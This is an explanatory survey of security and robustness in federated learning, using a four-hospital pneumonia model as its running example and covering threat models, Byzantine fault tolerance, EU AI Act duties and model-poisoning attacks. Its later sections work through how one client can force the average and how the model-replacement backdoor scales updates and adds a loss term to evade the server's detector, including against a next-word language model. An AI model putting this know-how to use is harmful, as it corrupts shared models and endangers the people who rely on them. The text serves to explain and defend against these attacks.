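# Security of shared models in collaborative machine learning, and why robustness is studied mainly as a security problem

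## What participants share in collaborative learning

In collaborative machine learning, several parties train or use one model together. Each contributes data, computing power or predictions, and each receives a better model than it could have built alone. In the best-known form, federated learning, the parties keep their data where it is and exchange model parameters through a central server. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name and the basic algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had mobile phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is useful for training but often too private or too large to collect in a data centre.

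Wang, Pal and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Machine Learning*, trace the wider field to distributed learning, an older approach that split a computation over many machines to finish sooner. Federated learning drops the assumption that all participants hold similar data, and is meant to provide privacy and security rather than speed.

Suppose four hospitals want a model that recognises pneumonia on chest X-rays. A university hospital holds 10,000 labelled images, two regional hospitals hold 6,000 and 3,000, and a small clinic holds 1,000. Medical confidentiality and data protection law make it hard to gather the images in one place, so the hospitals train a shared model instead and hire a contractor to run the server.

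Most medical work of this kind is still simulated, according to *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026), but real deployments exist. In *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026), centres in Heidelberg and Utrecht jointly trained a model that outlines the organs at risk when children receive abdominal radiotherapy. Firewalls prevented the two sites from connecting directly, so the Heidelberg client uploaded its model weights to a cloud drive. A stand-in client inside the Utrecht network fetched them and passed them to the server, and the combined model went back by the same route.

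### One round of training

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, its parameters or weights, and training adjusts them until the model's errors on the training data become small. Federated training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, describe the usual sequence:

1. The server selects the clients (the participants that hold data) for the round. A phone typically qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on wi-fi. Hospitals usually all take part.
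2. The server sends the selected clients the current global model, written $w_t$ for round $t$, and a training program.
3. Each client $k$ trains the model on its own data. For each small batch $b$ of examples it computes how the error $\ell$ changes with the parameters, and takes a step of size $\eta$ in the direction that reduces the error: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$. It may go through its whole dataset several times.
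4. The client sends its result, $w^k_{t+1}$, to the server, and the server combines the results.
5. The server installs the combination as the new global model, and the next round begins.

For step 4, McMahan and colleagues proposed federated averaging, a mean that weights each client by the size of its dataset:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

Here $K$ is the number of clients, $n_k$ is the number of examples that client $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total. The four hospitals have weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. If one parameter is 0.40 and they return 0.42, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.60, its new value is 0.42. The clinic's value of 0.60 is the furthest from the others, but it has little effect on the result because its weight is only 0.05.

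That protection is weak, because a single clinic's value can move the mean by any amount. If a software fault made the clinic return 40.60, the new value would be 2.42, far from anything the other three computed. The server also never receives the images, so the basic algorithm cannot check the reported image count $n_k$. A clinic that claimed 100,000 images would get 84% of the weight.

Instead of its trained model, a client can send its update, which is the difference between that model and the one it received. The averaging weights sum to one, so adding the weighted average of the updates to $w_t$ gives the same new model.

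The average of two separately trained neural networks can be arbitrarily bad. McMahan and colleagues tested averaging with two networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network alone. This is why every round begins with a common model. The consequence for security is that every participant in the basic scheme receives all the parameters.

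### Phones, institutions and peers

Federated learning on phones and federated learning between institutions use the same formula under very different conditions. Avent and colleagues put a typical phone population at between a million and ten billion devices, of which 50 to 5,000 take part in a given round. A phone will probably contribute only once to a training task, and the designers expect 5% or more of the selected devices to drop out before they report. Institutional projects have 2 to 100 clients, which are nearly always available, have known identities and can participate in every round. An attacker who controls one phone may therefore achieve nothing, but an attacker who controls one of the four hospitals could have a large effect and try again each round.

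Institutions can sign contracts with one another, but much of the difficulty lies in reaching those agreements. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 researchers, platform developers and people at client organisations, mainly in healthcare and finance. Adoption remained limited, and interviewees cited obstacles including trust between the parties, privacy regulation and the cost of agreeing on common standards.

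Honest institutions also differ in what their data represent. *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction* (2026) reports on two health organisations that defined iron deficiency by the same blood-test threshold. One had screened blood donors, and the other had tested and monitored hospital patients. Researchers call such differences heterogeneity, and the data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Because of these differences, honest clients can send quite different updates.

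Some systems use peer-to-peer learning, which needs no server. Each participant trains locally, exchanges parameters with a few neighbours, and averages what it receives with its own. There is no single global model, though the local copies gradually converge. The four hospitals would no longer have a single point of failure or depend on the contractor. But each would receive its neighbours' individual updates and have to judge for itself whether to use them. Somebody would still have to choose the model and the algorithm, and find the fault when training goes wrong.

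### Who can read and change each part

A hospital sends its updates to the server. The server receives only numbers, so the hospital can put anything it likes into an update. The server can read each update, and so can anyone who intercepts an unprotected connection; an interceptor may also be able to alter it. Updates can reveal data, and McMahan and colleagues noted that, for a simple model based on word counts, an update can show exactly which words a user has entered. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, prevents it from reading individual ones.

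The server and every participating client can read the global model. Clients can change it only through their updates, but the server can overwrite it directly and send clients different versions. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), which proposes a secure aggregation protocol, considers a malicious server that gives users different parameters and compares their responses to infer something about their data. Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, exclude the malicious server from their analysis because it can, by design, manipulate clients that accept its model without further checks, so there is no protection to analyse. In a set-up like the one between Heidelberg and Utrecht, whoever controls the cloud drive could also read or replace the weights in transit unless encryption and signatures protect them.

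After training, the hospitals might offer their model through a prediction interface, or API. A doctor elsewhere submits an X-ray and receives a probability of pneumonia. The doctor sees the model's answers but not its parameters, which is called black-box access. The operator of the interface can change the model and see the submitted images. Users cannot edit the model, but they choose its inputs, and a user who submits enough of them can train an imitation on the answers. Avent and colleagues point out that if the model runs on a user's own device, fully compromising the device exposes the parameters. Security researchers call this white-box access.

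Training data is a special case because federated learning is designed to avoid sharing it. Each hospital alone can read and change its own images, but all four depend on the quality of one another's images. The radiologists who label the images and the software that prepares them also affect the data. A bug that inverts the pixels at one site is hard to find because the server cannot inspect the images directly. Wang and colleagues describe other collaborative schemes that send raw data to a central node. Participants may also use a public dataset, which everyone can read and which its maintainers and contributors can change.

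Finally, the hospitals could publish their finished weights as a model file, or start from a file that somebody else published. The iron deficiency project used a frozen foundation model, a large network that already represented blood-count data, and jointly trained only a small classifier. Training the large network jointly would have required participants to send roughly a thousand times as many parameters per round. Anyone who downloads a published file can read every parameter in it, alter their copy, and release it again. The publisher and the hosting site can alter the original.

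### Where an attacker might stand

These access rights leave four positions for an attacker: client, server, outsider and user of the finished model. Avent and colleagues define an attacker at the client or server as anyone with full administrative access to that machine, whether by design or after a break-in. A reputable hospital can therefore count as a malicious client if one of its computers is compromised. An attacker at the server sees more than any client because every message passes through the server.

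Some attackers don't tamper with training. An honest-but-curious participant follows the protocol but studies whatever it receives, as a contractor would if it ran the training correctly but kept the hospitals' updates for its own purposes. An outsider has no role in training and must intercept communications or break in. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, also class end users as external adversaries, since they have access to the final trained model and may misuse it. One party can hold several positions, as each of the four hospitals is a client during training and a user afterwards. Two hospitals could also coordinate their updates. Researchers usually set out such assumptions in a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

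### Security and robustness

Information security has three standard objectives: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The US government's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (NIST, 2004) defines confidentiality as keeping to authorised restrictions on who may access and disclose information. As quoted in the InterPARES Trust terminology database, it defines integrity as guarding information against improper modification or destruction, and a loss of availability as a disruption of access to information or of its use.

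Confidentiality, integrity and availability all apply to a shared model, with some adjustment. Confidentiality covers the patients whose data produced the updates, as well as the parameters, which the hospitals may not want to give away. Integrity requires that nobody has improperly altered the parameters or the resulting diagnoses. Availability requires that training can finish and that doctors get their answers in time. The categories overlap in practice. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists model poisoning (corrupting the model itself) under both availability and integrity. A diagnostic model that has become useless is in effect unavailable, even if its interface still responds.

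A model can satisfy all three objectives and still be wrong. The pneumonia model, for example, could fail on images from a new scanner without any attack. It would then lack robustness, which Raynal and Troncoso define as the reliability and correctness of the model's output. Attacks, in which somebody deliberately tries to influence the model, can undermine robustness, and so can non-malicious failures, such as poor data or a lost connection. Robustness overlaps with integrity but is not the same thing, and it does not include confidentiality. A server that reconstructs a patient's X-ray from an update seriously breaches confidentiality without making any diagnosis less accurate.

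Definitions of robustness vary. Vassilev and colleagues use the term to mean the ability to withstand security and privacy challenges, and exclude inaccuracy caused by design flaws without an adversary. Raj P V and colleagues include the ability to recover automatically from adverse conditions, and accept that structural conditions, as well as malicious actors, can impair a model. The definition a study uses therefore determines which failures it counts. Avent and colleagues consider non-malicious failures generally less damaging than attacks but potentially more common, though they give no measured rate. Keeping the data local also makes such failures harder to repair. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) lists monitoring, debugging and rollback (returning to an earlier model version) among the operational difficulties of decentralised training.

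For the four hospitals, the main exposures are these:

| Shared part | Attribute most at risk | Typical attack | Typical honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | Confidentiality, integrity | The server infers patient data from an update, or an intruder at the clinic sends a manipulated one | A connection drops before the clinic can report, or a software fault distorts its numbers |
| Global model | Integrity | The server sends one hospital a deliberately altered version | The average fits the university hospital's patients and performs poorly at the clinic |
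| Prediction interface | Confidentiality, availability | A user collects answers to build a copy, or floods the service with costly queries | The service goes down, or doctors submit images from an unfamiliar scanner |
| Training data | Integrity | An insider plants images that teach the model a false association | Radiologists mislabel images, or a preprocessing bug inverts the pixels |
| Published model files | Integrity | Someone replaces the file with a version that contains hidden behaviour | A hospital installs an outdated version or prepares its images in the wrong format |

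## Why robustness came to be studied as defence against attackers

The four hospitals' model could fail because somebody attacks it or because something breaks. Most research on robustness in collaborative learning concerns attacks, although one of its central terms, the Byzantine fault, comes from work on unreliable computers and originally covered any malfunction.

### The Byzantine generals

Lamport, Shostak and Pease wrote *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) because they wanted to build reliable computer systems from parts that sometimes fail. NASA, the US Army's research office and a missile defence command helped fund the work. The standard solution is to have several processors calculate the same result and take a majority vote. The vote works only if the working processors all start from the same input, and a faulty component can prevent this by giving them conflicting values.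 For example, a weak signal on a shared wire may look like a 0 to one processor and a 1 to another.

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" poses the problem as a story about several generals who have surrounded a city and must agree, by messenger, whether to attack or retreat, though some of them may be traitors. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. This is impossible with three generals, one of them a traitor, if a traitor can put anything he likes in a message. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack, and Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. Coping with $m$ traitors takes at least $3m+1$ generals.

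When Lamport and colleagues apply the result to computers, the commander is the unit that supplies the input, the lieutenants are the processors, and "loyal" means nonfaulty. A traitor is any faulty component, whether it sends nothing, sends nonsense or happens to send the most damaging values possible. A broken communication line also counts, because the basic algorithm cannot distinguish it from a broken processor.

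The way processors should sign their messages depends on whether the faults are random or malicious. To guard against random malfunction, Lamport and colleagues suggest multiplying the message, written as a number, by a secret odd number $K$ and using the remainder after division by $P$, a large power of two, as the signature. A malfunctioning processor would produce the right signature with a probability of about $1/P$. An intelligent opponent, however, could often calculate $K$ from one message and its signature. Designing a signature that resists what they call "malicious intelligence" is a problem in cryptography.

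Lamport told the problem as a story about traitorous generals partly to attract attention to it. In a later note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, he explains that a well-known puzzle about dining philosophers had received more attention than it deserved because it came with a story, and that he wanted similar attention for his own problem. He originally made the generals Albanian, but changed this after a colleague pointed out that some Albanians might read the paper. Lamport and his two collaborators had already published the underlying problem, and he writes that the main reason for the 1982 paper was to give it the new name.

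### From faults to adversaries

In 2017 two groups applied the idea to training machine-learning models. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, released in March, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) started from the scale of modern training. Google had reportedly used 16,000 processors to train one image classifier, and more machines mean more crashes and calculation errors. In the worst case some machines behave arbitrarily. The paper attributed this in practice to stalled processes or to biases in how the data are spread over the machines, and did not list attackers among the causes.

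The mathematics nevertheless describes a very capable opponent. Byzantine workers (the machines that compute updates) know the whole system, including the updates that the others send, and can cooperate. Blanchard and colleagues used this assumption to prove that no weighted average can withstand even one of them. If the server computes $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ from the updates $V_i$ with weights $\lambda_i$, the last of $n$ workers can force any result $U$ by sending

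$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\right)$$

In the earlier example, the three larger hospitals together contributed 0.39 to the average. The clinic has a weight of 0.05, so an intruder there who knew what the others had sent could set the parameter to exactly 1.00 by sending 12.20. A software fault could move the average just as far, but it could reach a chosen value only by accident.

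In December the work appeared at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, under the title *Machine Learning with Adversaries*. Although the title mentions only adversaries, the abstract lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data as causes of failure, as well as attackers who want to compromise the entire system.

Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, focused on attackers from the start because they had federated learning on phones in mind. They argued that the operator of a data centre can protect training through the design of the system, its hardware and monitoring, but that federated learning uses devices that belong to other people, which an outsider could reprogram. They assumed that the machines under an attacker's control, called Byzantine machines, have access to all the data on every machine and even the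 random numbers the server generates. They proposed a method that still learns approximately the right model even if slightly fewer than half of the machines are Byzantine in any round.

Chen and colleagues' model keeps some of the older thinking about reliability. The server has to know how many Byzantine machines to expect, and they suggest estimating this from statistics on past system failures. Such statistics might show how often phones crash, but they are a poor guide to how many phones an attacker would take over. The model also counts any machine that fails to send a message as Byzantine, so a phone with a flat battery falls into the same category as one under an attacker's control, although Chen and colleagues leave the intermittent availability of phones and uneven data to future work.

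Both groups assume that honest machines draw their data from the same distribution. This is reasonable when one company splits its own data at random among machines, but it does not fit the four hospitals. Blanchard and colleagues count biased data among the causes of Byzantine failure, so an honest clinic with unusual patients could count toward the limit on faulty workers. Lamport and colleagues did not face this problem in the same form, because their sound processors all return the same output when given the same input.

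### Describing the opponent

Researchers who defend against an attacker have to describe that attacker in a threat model. The 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, the type of learning, and the stage at which the attack occurs.

Raj P V and colleagues use similar categories to describe attackers in federated learning by their capabilities, knowledge and goals. Besides corrupting its updates, a malicious participant can choose training settings such as the number of passes over its data. An attacker's knowledge ranges from none to complete, and it can grow if the attacker stays for many rounds. The attacker may aim to damage the whole model, damage its performance on one chosen task, infer facts about the training data, or reconstruct the data.

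Two attackers and one fault at the hospitals would look like this:

| Case | Goal | Knowledge | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder at the clinic | Make the model miss pneumonia whenever an image carries a small mark | The global model and the clinic's images | Change the clinic's labels and updates |
| Contractor that runs the server | Reconstruct patients' X-rays | Every hospital's individual update | Read the updates while running the training correctly |
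| Preprocessing bug at the clinic | None | None | Invert the clinic's images in every round |

A threat model makes claims about security testable. A defence against the intruder may do nothing about the contractor, and a reader can see this at once if the researchers have described both. The bug is harder to classify. It affects the training data, so a researcher could file it under data poisoning, but the questions about goals and knowledge don't apply to it. The scheme also leaves out questions that matter more for a bug, such as how often it occurs and how long it would go unnoticed.

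### What the surveys cover

Surveys of the field show the same emphasis. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning*, open with the example of hospitals that jointly train a lung cancer detector. They classify threats by the adversary's goal, separating threats to integrity from threats to privacy. Among the threats to integrity, they describe the "compromise attack", which ruins the model's performance. They acknowledge that system failures and network congestion can have the same effect, but restrict the rest of the survey to adversarial manipulation.

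Raynal and Troncoso make a similar choice. They mention non-malicious failures in their introduction, but later exclude aggregation methods designed to handle them. They cite 26 works on the two kinds of aggregation they analyse, and two as examples of methods for unreliable communication and for participants who drop out. This is only a rough comparison, because they were not trying to count the literature. They also exclude methods that each participant applies locally, such as cleaning its own data, because an attacker would not cooperate. That reasoning is sound for attackers, but a hospital with mislabelled images may need to clean its data.

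Raj P V and colleagues criticise earlier surveys for looking at robustness from a single dominant angle, such as security, privacy or uneven data, and leaving a fragmented picture. Their own survey covers more, including aggregation strategies that aim at good outcomes as well as security, but they still describe their view of robustness as "threat-centric". Their category of performance threats could include non-malicious causes, yet they introduce it with poisoning, free-riding (taking the model without contributing properly), attacks on the communication channel and denial of service. Their literature search may have contributed to this focus, because the listed search terms include "FL Attacks", "FL Security" and "Threats to Robustness", and none refers to faults, errors or dropout.

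Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026) make a broader comparison in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, rating 15 earlier surveys on how well they cover various topics. They rate eight as covering attacks and defences substantially and four as covering heterogeneity substantially, but none as covering both. The comparison has no separate column for faults without an attacker. The ratings are not neutral, since Dang and colleagues use them to show the gap that their own "security-centered" survey fills. That survey discusses dropped clients, failed gateways and incompatible software under system heterogeneity. Honest failures are therefore studied, but much of that work may go by another name, such as heterogeneity or communication efficiency, and so be left out of surveys of robustness.

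There seems to be no count that separates research on attackers from research on faults. Zhang (2026) comes closest in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, which classifies the papers cited in 16 systematic reviews of AI security and privacy. After removing duplicates, he found 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Zhang counts a paper as a defence only if there is an attack to defend against, so a study of mislabelled hospital images would probably fall into the excluded "Other" category, if a security review cited it at all. The claim that research on robustness is mostly about attackers therefore rests on how researchers have built their surveys, which is weaker evidence than a count would be.

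### Why the attacker prevailed

Researchers rarely explain why they chose this framing, so any account of their reasons is partly inference. Chen and colleagues give the most direct explanation, for phones. The participants are strangers, the server cannot inspect their data or software, and with a million devices or more it would be rash to assume that all of them are honest. This explanation is less convincing for institutions that know one another, although an intruder could still break in. It also does not explain why designers think of an attacker first, since a server that cannot see the clinic's images will miss an accidental labelling error as easily as a deliberate one.

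Assuming an attacker also makes the mathematics easier to set up. To prove that a system withstands honest faults, a researcher has to know which faults occur and how often, which is hard to find out. A worst-case analysis does not require that knowledge. Blanchard and colleagues define resilience as a property that must hold whatever the Byzantine workers send, even if they choose it after seeing the honest updates. Many researchers infer that such a guarantee also covers honest faults.

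Assuming an attacker also helps with experiments. An attacker has a goal, so the experimenter can measure whether the attacker reached it, for example by how far accuracy fell. Raynal and Troncoso formalise this as a game. A challenger prepares one benign and one malicious update and shows one of them to a participant. The participant must say which it is, using only its own data and whatever else it has observed. A well-meant but faulty update has no obvious place in this game.

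The test is less decisive than it looks because, as Raynal and Troncoso point out, researchers usually try a new defence against a selection of known attacks rather than an opponent who adapts to it. They also concede that what counts as undesired influence on a model is subjective and depends on the application. Lamport and colleagues had faced the same difficulty. They wanted to ensure that a few traitors could not make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they did not try to define a bad plan.

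The published NIPS (2017) peer reviews of *Machine Learning with Adversaries* suggest another reason. One reviewer noted that the proposed rule, Krum, was far less accurate than plain averaging when no worker was faulty, and became worthwhile only when a third of the workers were Byzantine. The reviewer argued that averaging would remain very competitive at realistic failure rates, so the motivation for the method was questionable. The authors' reply did not change this reviewer's negative vote. Another reviewer liked the paper for examining what can be done under very pessimistic conditions, whereas earlier work had assumed well-behaved participants.

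Defences that reduce accuracy in every round of training would be hard to justify if all faults were accidents, because accidents rarely happen on the scale these defences are designed for. The possibility of an attacker makes them easier to justify, since past failure rates do not predict an attack and a single hostile worker can control an average. But this justification is only as strong as the evidence that such attackers exist and can get into the training, which researchers in 2017 largely assumed.

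The influence of the security field is harder to judge. The early work did not depend on its conferences or methods, though both were available. Blanchard and colleagues took the idea of Byzantine faults from distributed computing and published at a machine-learning conference. Chen and colleagues based their method on the geometric median, which statisticians had long used to limit the effect of outliers. Security conferences may have done more to sustain the framing than to create it. In Zhang's sample, security venues have 189 papers on attacks and 90 on defences, while AI venues have 332 on attacks and 297 on defences. NeurIPS, formerly NIPS, has more papers on defences than on attacks.

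Zhang attributes the surplus of attack papers to incentives. A researcher can publish an attack by showing that one system fails under one set of conditions, but a defence has to work across many models and datasets, and against attackers who adapt, without making the model much slower or less accurate. A later attack may also break the defence, which then looks like a temporary repair, whereas attacks still count as discoveries. An academic group can demonstrate a weakness in a laboratory, but protecting a real product can be expensive, requiring new hardware or years of maintenance, and companies that do this work have little reason to publish it.

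Zhang considers two objections. One is that a young field needs to map the threats before it can defend against them, so a surplus of research on attacks may be appropriate. He accepts this for some areas, but notes that the gap widened between 2017 and 2022, when one would have expected it to close as the field matured. The other objection is that good defences already exist but nobody uses them, so more papers would not help. He partly agrees, and broadens his proposal to include engineering and deployment.

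His numbers need some caution because they reflect what reviewers chose to cite and depend heavily on each review's topic. One review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defences, while a review of certified robustness (mathematical guarantees about a model's behaviour) cites 162 defences and 19 attacks. Two of the reviews cover the recovery of private data from shared updates in federated learning. One cites 50 attacks and 28 defences, and the other cites 40 attacks and 14 defences, so the imbalance extends to collaborative learning, at least for privacy.

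The incentive argument explains why attacks outnumber defences, but not why both outnumber studies of honest faults. It could be extended to explain this, though Zhang does not do so. Each new attack gives other researchers a reason to publish a defence, and each defence gives them a target for the next attack. A study of honest faults does not prompt further papers in this way. It would also need access to running systems and long-term records, and might find only an unsurprising failure rate. This explanation seems plausible, but no one has tested it against what happened to actual papers.

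### Two separate duties in European law

The European Union's AI Act divides the subject differently, separating robustness from cybersecurity. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, which would probably include the pneumonia model, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness here means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. The article gives technical redundancy, such as backups, as one way to achieve this, similar to the duplicate processors of 1982. Cybersecurity covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the system's behaviour, including through data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

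In Article 15, "robustness" therefore means almost the opposite of what it means in the NIST taxonomy, where Vassilev and colleagues exclude inaccuracy not caused by an adversary. Much of the published research on robust aggregation in machine learning would count as cybersecurity under Article 15. If the hospitals tested their model only against poisoning, they would have evidence about its cybersecurity but little about how the model performs when a scanner is faulty or a connection is lost.

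The legal division is hard to apply during training. When the clinic sends a strange update, the server may be unable to tell whether a bug or an intruder produced it, so the same check may have to serve both duties. A hospital that deliberately poisons the model is also hard to classify, because it is an authorised participant and not obviously the "unauthorised third party" that the article describes.

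## Attacks through the model updates that participants send

An attacker who controls a client in federated learning can corrupt the client's training data and then train normally (data poisoning), or edit the update itself (model poisoning). Model poisoning gives the attacker more freedom because the update does not have to be one that real training would produce.

### How one client controls the mean

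The formula by which Blanchard and colleagues showed that one client can force any weighted average becomes simpler for a plain mean, in which each of the $n$ clients has the weight $1/n$. If client $n$ is malicious and wants the mean of the updates $u_i$ to equal $\tau$, it sends

$$u_n = n\tau - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} u_i$$

The term $n\tau$ makes up for the division by $n$, and the subtraction cancels what the other clients sent.

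Suppose ten clients send updates for a parameter that is currently 0. Nine honest clients each send +0.1, but the attacker wants the parameter to become −1. The honest updates add up to 0.9, so the attacker sends 10 × (−1) − 0.9 = −10.9. The ten updates then add up to −10, and their mean is −1. The attacker can choose the whole model by repeating this calculation for every parameter.

The attacker doesn't need to know the honest updates exactly. An error in its estimate of their sum moves the mean off target by only a tenth as much. An attacker who ignored the honest clients would send −10 and get a mean of −0.91. When clients hold similar data, the attacker can easily get a better estimate by first training honestly and assuming that the others got the same result. If its own honest update is 0.08, it will estimate the sum of the other nine as 0.72 and send −10.72, and the mean will be −0.982.

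A client could also gain influence by overstating the size of its dataset, as the clinic could in the hospital example. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, rules this out in its baseline by giving every client the same weight. But equal weights do not limit the update itself, and the attacker in the example had no more weight than anyone else. The size of its update, 109 times that of an honest one, might reveal the attack. A server that inspects individual updates could reject it, but a server that uses secure aggregation would see only the total of −10 and could not tell which client was responsible.

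### Untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and backdoors

*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) defines an untargeted attack as one that tries to lower the model's accuracy on any input. The hospitals' model would then miss pneumonia in some patients and report it in healthy ones. A targeted attack lowers accuracy only on chosen inputs, such as children's X-rays. A backdoor is a targeted attack in which the chosen inputs carry a trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of the image. According to *FAROS* (2026), which proposes a defence, a successful backdoor must make the model give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present, while keeping its performance on normal inputs similar to an honest model's.

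Researchers disagree about whether targeted or untargeted attacks are worse. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr consider untargeted attacks more severe because they can cripple the model completely. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, find them less interesting because the attacker gains nothing lasting and the server will notice the damage. The server could then block groups of clients in turn to find the cause. Which is worse probably depends on the attacker's motive. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, give the example of a company that attacks a competitor's system. An obvious failure would satisfy that company, but not someone who wants one particular patient misdiagnosed.

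### Replacing the global model

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, used the weakness of the mean to insert a backdoor. Their attacker wants to install a complete model $X$, which performs the ordinary task well and also contains the backdoor. The server computes the new global model as

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

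Here $G^t$ is the current global model, $L_i^{t+1}$ is the model that client $i$ returns, $n$ is the total number of clients, $m$ is the number selected for the round, and $\eta$ controls how far one round can move the model. Near the end of training, the honest clients' changes are small and point in different directions, so they roughly cancel. The attacker can therefore leave them out of the calculation and submit

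$$\tilde{L}^{t+1} \approx \frac{n}{\eta}\left(X - G^t\right) + G^t$$

The attacker trains $X$ on a mixture of normal and backdoor examples, subtracts the current global model from $X$, and multiplies the result by $n/\eta$. This factor was 100 in both main experiments. An attacker who doesn't know $n$ or $\eta$ can increase the factor each round and check when the backdoor begins to work.

One experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. There were 100 clients, and the server selected ten per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. When one malicious client took part in a single round, the backdoor immediately worked on almost 100% of the test images, and accuracy on the main task did not fall. Data poisoning without the scaling failed in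 the same test. When the attack continued over 100 rounds, an attacker with 1% of the clients did as well as a data-poisoning attacker with 20%.

In the other experiment, a model learned to predict the next word in posts by about 83,000 Reddit users, each of whom counted as a client. The attacker wanted the model to complete a chosen phrase with a chosen word, such as a brand name. An attacker who controlled 0.01% of the clients, or about eight users, achieved an average success rate of 50%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report in their results that data poisoning needed 2.5% of the clients for a similar effect, but their introduction gives the number as 400 clients, which is only about 0.5%.

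The image experiment favoured the attacker. Only the attacker had training images with the chosen feature, and the test used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three photographs. The result shows that one client can insert a backdoor in one round, but it is weaker evidence of how well the backdoor would work on new photographs of green cars.

Scaling by 100 also makes the update conspicuous. Bagdasaryan and colleagues addressed this by adding a second term to the attacker's training objective:

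$$\mathcal{L}_{model} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{class} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{ano}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{class}$ measures errors on the normal and backdoor examples, and $\mathcal{L}_{ano}$ measures how abnormal the model would look to the server's detector. Lowering $\alpha$ makes the attacker's model harder to detect but may weaken the backdoor. If the detector checks only the size of an update, the attacker can scale the update up to the permitted limit. This only partially replaces the global model, but it can still produce a working backdoor.

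### Why a backdoor is hard to notice and may fade

The server can detect a loss of accuracy by testing each new global model on examples with known answers. This test rarely reveals a backdoor because, as Guo and colleagues explain, the model performs normally on normal inputs. A few triggered examples in the test set would hardly help. CIFAR-10 contains only 30 green cars among its tens of thousands of images, so a model that misclassified them all would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point in overall accuracy. To find the backdoor this way, a tester would have to guess the trigger and test it separately.

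Baruch and colleagues point out that a loss of accuracy can also escape notice when a server trains a model for a new task, because nobody knows what accuracy to expect. If the hospitals' model stopped improving at 80% accuracy, the hospitals might blame the clinic's unusual patients.

A backdoor may fade once the attacker stops sending updates. Honest clients keep training on their own data, which does not reinforce the backdoor, and their updates gradually overwrite the parameters that produce it. This is a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses one skill as it trains on others. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes the same risk of forgetting for a lone attacker, and contrasts this case with one where several malicious clients submit backdoored updates over many rounds.

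How quickly the backdoor fades depends on the trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the green-car backdoor faded faster than the striped-wall one. They suspected that honest clients' images had more in common with green cars, so honest training corrected that error sooner. In the word predictor, backdoors attached to common phrases also faded faster, though even a weak one remained effective for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors attached to rare phrases lasted longer because 94% of that model's weights were word embeddings, the numbers that represent individual words, and each client changed only the embeddings of words in its own data.

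Forgetting protects users only if honest training continues long enough. If the hospitals ended training one round after a successful attack and released that model, every copy would contain the backdoor.

### Small shifts among the honest updates

By 2019 researchers had proposed several aggregation rules to replace the mean. The median takes the middle value of each parameter, and the trimmed mean discards extreme values before averaging. Krum selects the update closest to its neighbours, and Bulyan combines Krum with trimming. All of these rules reject updates that are far from the rest. Baruch and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls several clients can damage the model with updates that stay close to the others.

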